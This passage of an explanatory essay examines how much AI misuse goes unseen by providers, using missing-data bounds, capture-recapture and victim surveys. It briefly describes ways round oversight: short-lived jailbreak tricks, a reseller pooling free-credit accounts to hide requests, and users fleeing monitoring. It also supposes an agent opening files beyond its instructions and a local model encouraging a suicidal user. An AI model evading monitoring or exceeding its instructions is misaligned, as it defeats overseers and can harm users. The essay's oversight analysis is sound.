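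Even when a model's developer can no longer act against misuse, others can do so without reading the prompts on a private computer. A vendor that hosts an open model can monitor its own servers, companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for, and organisations can repair their networks. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

Supporters of open models reply that most local use is ordinary and benefits from privacy. Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on closed models mistook some of its work for an attack and blocked it, so the company switched to open-weight models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Many of them have a commercial interest in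 open models, but the Hugging Face example supports their point about defence.

No study has measured what share of local use is ordinary. It is plausible that most of it is, since members of the local-model forum mostly gave control, privacy and cost as their reasons. But that wouldn't settle the argument about release, because even a very small share of harmful users could matter if the model were capable enough. If 99.99% of a million local users were harmless, 100 would not be. A capability test could help estimate how much damage those 100 could do, but it could not identify them, and monitoring every local user to find them would take away the privacy of the other 999,900.

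## What can be inferred from a partial view

Nobody has measured what share of unseen AI use is harmful, so any overall misuse rate combines a measurement with a guess. Statisticians have faced the same problem for decades when people refuse to answer surveys or drop out of medical trials, and their methods for missing data show how much can be concluded from a partial record.

### Bounds without assumptions

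Suppose a study covers 40% of all conversations with AI models and finds misuse in 0.1% of them. Both numbers are invented, since nobody publishes the totals from which a study could work out its own coverage. The overall rate is a weighted average of the seen and unseen parts:

overall rate = c × s + (1 − c) × u

If a study covers 40% of conversations and finds misuse in 0.1% of them, the misuse rate in the other 60% could still be anything from 0 to 100%. If no unseen conversation involves misuse, the overall rate is 0.4 × 0.1%, or 0.04%. If every one of them does, it is 60.04%.

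The range is 60 percentage points wide, equal to the unseen share. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) gives the general form of this result, which the economist Charles Manski published in 1989. A larger sample from the same source would not narrow the range. Ten times as many conversations would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but provide no information about the other 60%.

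Manski's approach is called partial identification because the data narrow a quantity to a range without fixing its value. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), researchers had traditionally assumed that they could learn either the exact value or nothing. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried similar bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide. The bounds can be very wide for election polls. In a May 2024 poll that Dominitz and Manski analysed, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had answered. Without assumptions, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%.

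The upper end of 60.04% is implausible, but the lower end is useful. If the study labelled its conversations correctly, at least 0.04% of all conversations involve misuse, whatever happens in the ones it could not see. Out of a billion conversations a month, that would be at least 400,000. A regulator who thinks that is too many does not need to know u.

### Adding a guess about the unseen part

A narrower range requires an assumption. One simple way to state it is as a ratio, k, of the unseen misuse rate to the seen one. Then u = k × s, and

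overall rate = s × (c + k × (1 − c))

The table applies this to the same study.

| k | Misuse rate in unseen use | Overall misuse rate | Share of all misuse that is unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02% | 0.052% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.22% | 82% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.64% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 60.04% | 99.9% |

Anyone who applies a rate from chat logs to all AI use implicitly assumes that k is 1. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random". It is hard to defend for AI use because customers choose zero data retention (ZDR), and the OpenRouter users whose prompts Aubakirova and colleagues could categorise had accepted a discount for sharing them.

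The statistician Donald Rubin argued that the assumption becomes safer as researchers take more background facts into account. A provider could try this with its ZDR customers, because it still knows their industry and size. If banks make up a third of these customers, it could give a third of the weight to the banks whose text it can read. But the result would be right only if banks that insisted on ZDR use AI in the same way as other banks. Manski replied to Rubin that, in general, extra background facts are not guaranteed to make the assumption any better.

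Under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Dominitz and Manski therefore prefer to limit how far the unseen part may differ from the seen part, without assuming that the two are equal. Limiting k to between 0.2 and 10, for example, gives an overall rate of 0.052% to 0.64%. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, but the range is still far narrower than 60 points. Pollsters can test their limits against election results, but researchers never get a full record of AI use to test theirs against.

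Working backwards can be easier. For the overall rate in this example to reach 0.5%, k would have to be about 7.7, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

### Is k high or low?

People with something to hide have a reason to avoid a provider's logs. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes criminals at all skill levels looking into self-hosted models to avoid moderation and account bans and to keep their work private.

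Others use commercial models through a reseller. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a service that sold access to Claude for 5 to 15% of the official price and took payment in cryptocurrency. The service passed requests through a pool of accounts that had claimed free credits, such as the $100 that AWS gives Bedrock accounts. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users. The reseller could read every prompt, but the model's provider saw only the pooled accounts, which would hide a pattern in one customer's requests. Many of the users may only have wanted a discount.

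However, most unseen traffic probably comes from companies doing routine work. The building firm's invoice agent may send several hundred harmless requests a night, which lowers the misuse rate of unseen traffic. Providers also decide which customers get ZDR. Even local use that involves criminal material can be innocent. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) sorted 97,895 discussion threads from cybercrime forums with an open-weight model, which they ran on their own equipment to keep the data under their control.

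Those threads also suggest criminals mostly use the same products as everyone else. Hughes and colleagues found little sign that people benefited from "Dark AI", chatbots sold as free of safety limits. A seller of hacking tools quoted by Check Point Research called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites a report on one hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies.

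This evidence comes from people who talk or get caught. Check Point Research notes that more capable criminals leave far fewer traces on open forums. Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may have no reason to post, but point out that sellers of criminal tools would gain from showing real results, and few have. That argument is weaker for someone who works alone.

Misuse of commercial tools can also go unnoticed. In January 2026 Check Point Research revealed VoidLink, a toolkit for attacking Linux computers, and at first thought a team had spent months on it. Files the developer had left exposed showed that one person had built a working version in under a week with a commercial AI programming tool from ByteDance. If the company behind a tool doesn't recognise such work as misuse, the seen rate leaves it out too.

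Both arguments about k can be right, because k is an average over very different routes. Suppose the unseen 60% consists of 55% company traffic with a k of 0.2 and 5% self-hosted use with a k of 10. The overall rate is then

0.04% + (0.55 × 0.02%) + (0.05 × 1%) = 0.101%

This is almost the same as the seen rate, so a researcher who assumed that k was 1 would get the total nearly right. But a single value of k cannot show that half of all misuse would come from the 5% of use that is self-hosted.

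### Do users move when monitoring tightens?

The value of k can also change because users, including large companies, react to monitoring. After Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule in June 2026, Nvidia limited Claude to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own models for internal work, and the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, according to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that the aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open models on servers with no outside connection. A large US utility also cancelled a test of Claude Fable because Anthropic would not promise irrevocable zero data retention.

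Both articles repeat one report by The Information, which relied partly on unnamed sources, and neither shows that the June rule alone caused these decisions. Northrop Grumman, for example, may have had its isolated servers for years. But moves like these would tend to lower k, because they remove harmless work from the logs and leave the misuse in them.

Criminals seem to have moved to locally run models less than their conversations suggest. Hughes and colleagues found that, from late 2024, tricks for getting past commercial safeguards usually worked for only a few days or a week. Forum members turned to sharing tricks for offline open models, which they found slower and much less useful. When the researchers extended their data to 10 July 2026, they found that forum members had begun using Claude on a large scale from January, mostly for ordinary programming in their illegal businesses.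 Check Point Research likewise saw people looking for the least strict commercial services instead of moving to models on their own machines.

People reacted quickly when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day after the ban and fell back over the next three. The number of Italians using bridges, a way of reaching the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% on average that week. But a ban is much harsher than monitoring, and these people were apparently trying to get back to the same service.

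Market shares are weaker evidence. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026. US government limits on access and Anthropic's retention rule both date from June, so they can explain only the end of that fall. Cheaper open models probably explain more of it.

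Displacement makes a provider's figures hard to interpret. Suppose misuse is 0.1% everywhere, and stricter monitoring then halves the rate the provider sees to 0.05%. If the offenders gave up, the overall rate would fall to 0.08%. If they all moved to unseen routes, the overall rate would stay at 0.1%, and k, the ratio of the unseen rate to the seen rate, would rise from 1 to about 2.7. The provider's logs would look the same in both cases.

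### Estimating a hidden population from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Capture-recapture applies the same reasoning to people who appear on two lists. Suppose a provider has identified 60 people who used AI for fraud, the police have identified 40, and four people are on both lists. Since four of the 40 police cases are on the provider's list, the provider has apparently found 10% of all such people. If 60 people are 10%, the total is

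60 × 40 ÷ 4 = 600

The two lists name 96 different people, so an estimated total of 600 would leave 504 on neither list. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) calls this method the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. Chance affects the estimate a great deal because only four people are on both lists. Three shared people would give a total of 800, and five would give 480.

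The method usually assumes that nobody joins or leaves the population between the two counts, that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other, and that everyone is equally likely to be caught. Tips between investigators break the second assumption. If the provider had passed names to the police and this had raised the overlap to 12, the estimate would fall to 200. Missed matches make the estimate too high. The police may know a suspect's name while the provider knows only an email address and a stolen card. If investigators recognised only two of the four shared people, the estimate would double to 1,200. Accounts are also a poor substitute for people, because one person may be behind several of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse.

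Self-hosted use is a bigger problem for the method, because someone who runs models only at home cannot appear on a provider's list. If 600 fraudsters use two providers' services and another 5,000 use only their own machines, the two providers' lists might still have four people in common and give an estimate of 600. The other 5,000 would not affect the result.

A police list could correct this if the police were equally likely to catch both kinds of fraudster. The provider's 60 people would then be about 1.1% of the 5,600, and the police would need about 370 cases to expect four matches. But the police would also have to notice AI use equally often in both groups, which is unlikely. A hosted account leaves records they can demand from a company, while a local model may leave traces only on a computer they have to find and unlock.

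Ignoring people's unequal chances of capture can bias a capture-recapture estimate in arbitrary ways (*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, 2024). Without assumptions, the number of people on neither list could be anything from zero upwards (*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, 2020). *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) recommends giving no estimate if researchers cannot justify an assumption about the people missing from every list. Nobody has yet offered a good assumption of this kind for self-hosted misuse.

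### The dark figure of crime

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes missing from police records. Governments estimate its size by surveying the public. The US National Crime Victimization Survey has interviewed a sample of households since the early 1970s about crimes they suffered, including those they did not report. In recent years, victims have said they reported fewer than half of violent crimes and about a third of property crimes to the police.

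Victim surveys can measure burglary because victims know they have been burgled. This carries over only partly to AI, because a pensioner can tell an interviewer that a letter cheated her out of her savings, but she probably can't say whether a model wrote it. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals used AI mainly to expand existing low-profit schemes, such as spam websites and romance scams. If they are right, a victim survey might show a rise in these schemes without showing how many involved AI.

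Researchers can also ask people about their own offences and use a coin toss to protect them. Respondents who get heads always answer yes, and the rest answer truthfully, so no single yes is an admission. The coin toss makes the estimate less precise. Even with 10,000 respondents, the margin of error is about two percentage points, far too large to measure something that one person in 1,000 does.

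### Harms that leave evidence outside the log

Victim surveys and police records can help only with harms that someone other than the user can notice. The table sorts some safety-relevant behaviour by the evidence it leaves outside AI usage records.

| Behaviour | Evidence outside the log | What that evidence usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and intrusion | Victims' losses and damaged systems | Whether the offender used a model, and how |
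| Staff pasting confidential text into AI tools | The employer's network monitoring | Use on personal devices |
| Unfair treatment by a deployer's system | Each person's own result | The pattern across everyone |
| An agent exceeding its instructions | Sometimes another organisation's records | What the agent was told to do |
| Planning that has not yet led to harm | Usually none | Everything |
| Distress in conversations with a local model | Perhaps what a friend or doctor notices | The conversation |

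Fraud and intrusion are the most promising cases for estimating k, because investigators can start from the victims and work back to the tools. Tracing the tools can fail, as it first did with VoidLink.

Check Point Research, whose parent company sells security software, reports that one in 31 prompts on the business networks it analysed posed a high risk of leaking sensitive data. Employees sent an average of 69 prompts a month, so each sent about two high-risk prompts a month. That count would not include a photo of a contract that an employee uploaded from her own phone.

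Outsiders can sometimes create their own evidence about whether an AI system treats people unfairly. A rejected job applicant knows only her own result, but researchers can send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, as they have long done to test human recruiters. This would be much harder with a system that decides which hospital patients to treat first, because researchers cannot send in invented patients. In that case, the deployer may be the only party able to see a pattern of unfair treatment.

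An agent that exceeds its instructions may leave even less evidence for others to find. If the building firm's invoice agent opened the payroll files, no supplier or customer would notice. The firm's trace might show it, but only to someone who knew the agent was not supposed to open them. A provider that held the text could compare the agent's actions with its instructions, if the firm had written down what the agent was not allowed to do.

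Planning leaves no outside trace until somebody acts on it. Someone might question a model for weeks about attacking a water supply and then lose interest, leaving no victim or police record. If the person went ahead, the evidence would come too late to prevent the harm. The provider of a hosted model has some chance of noticing the plan, but if the model runs locally, investigators would need another reason to examine the computer.

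If someone tells a hosted chatbot that he wants to die, the provider can show him a crisis line and count how often this happens. A model running on his own laptop might also suggest a crisis line, or it might encourage him, and neither its maker nor his family would know. A health survey could ask people whether they confide in a local model, but those in the most distress may be the least likely to answer.
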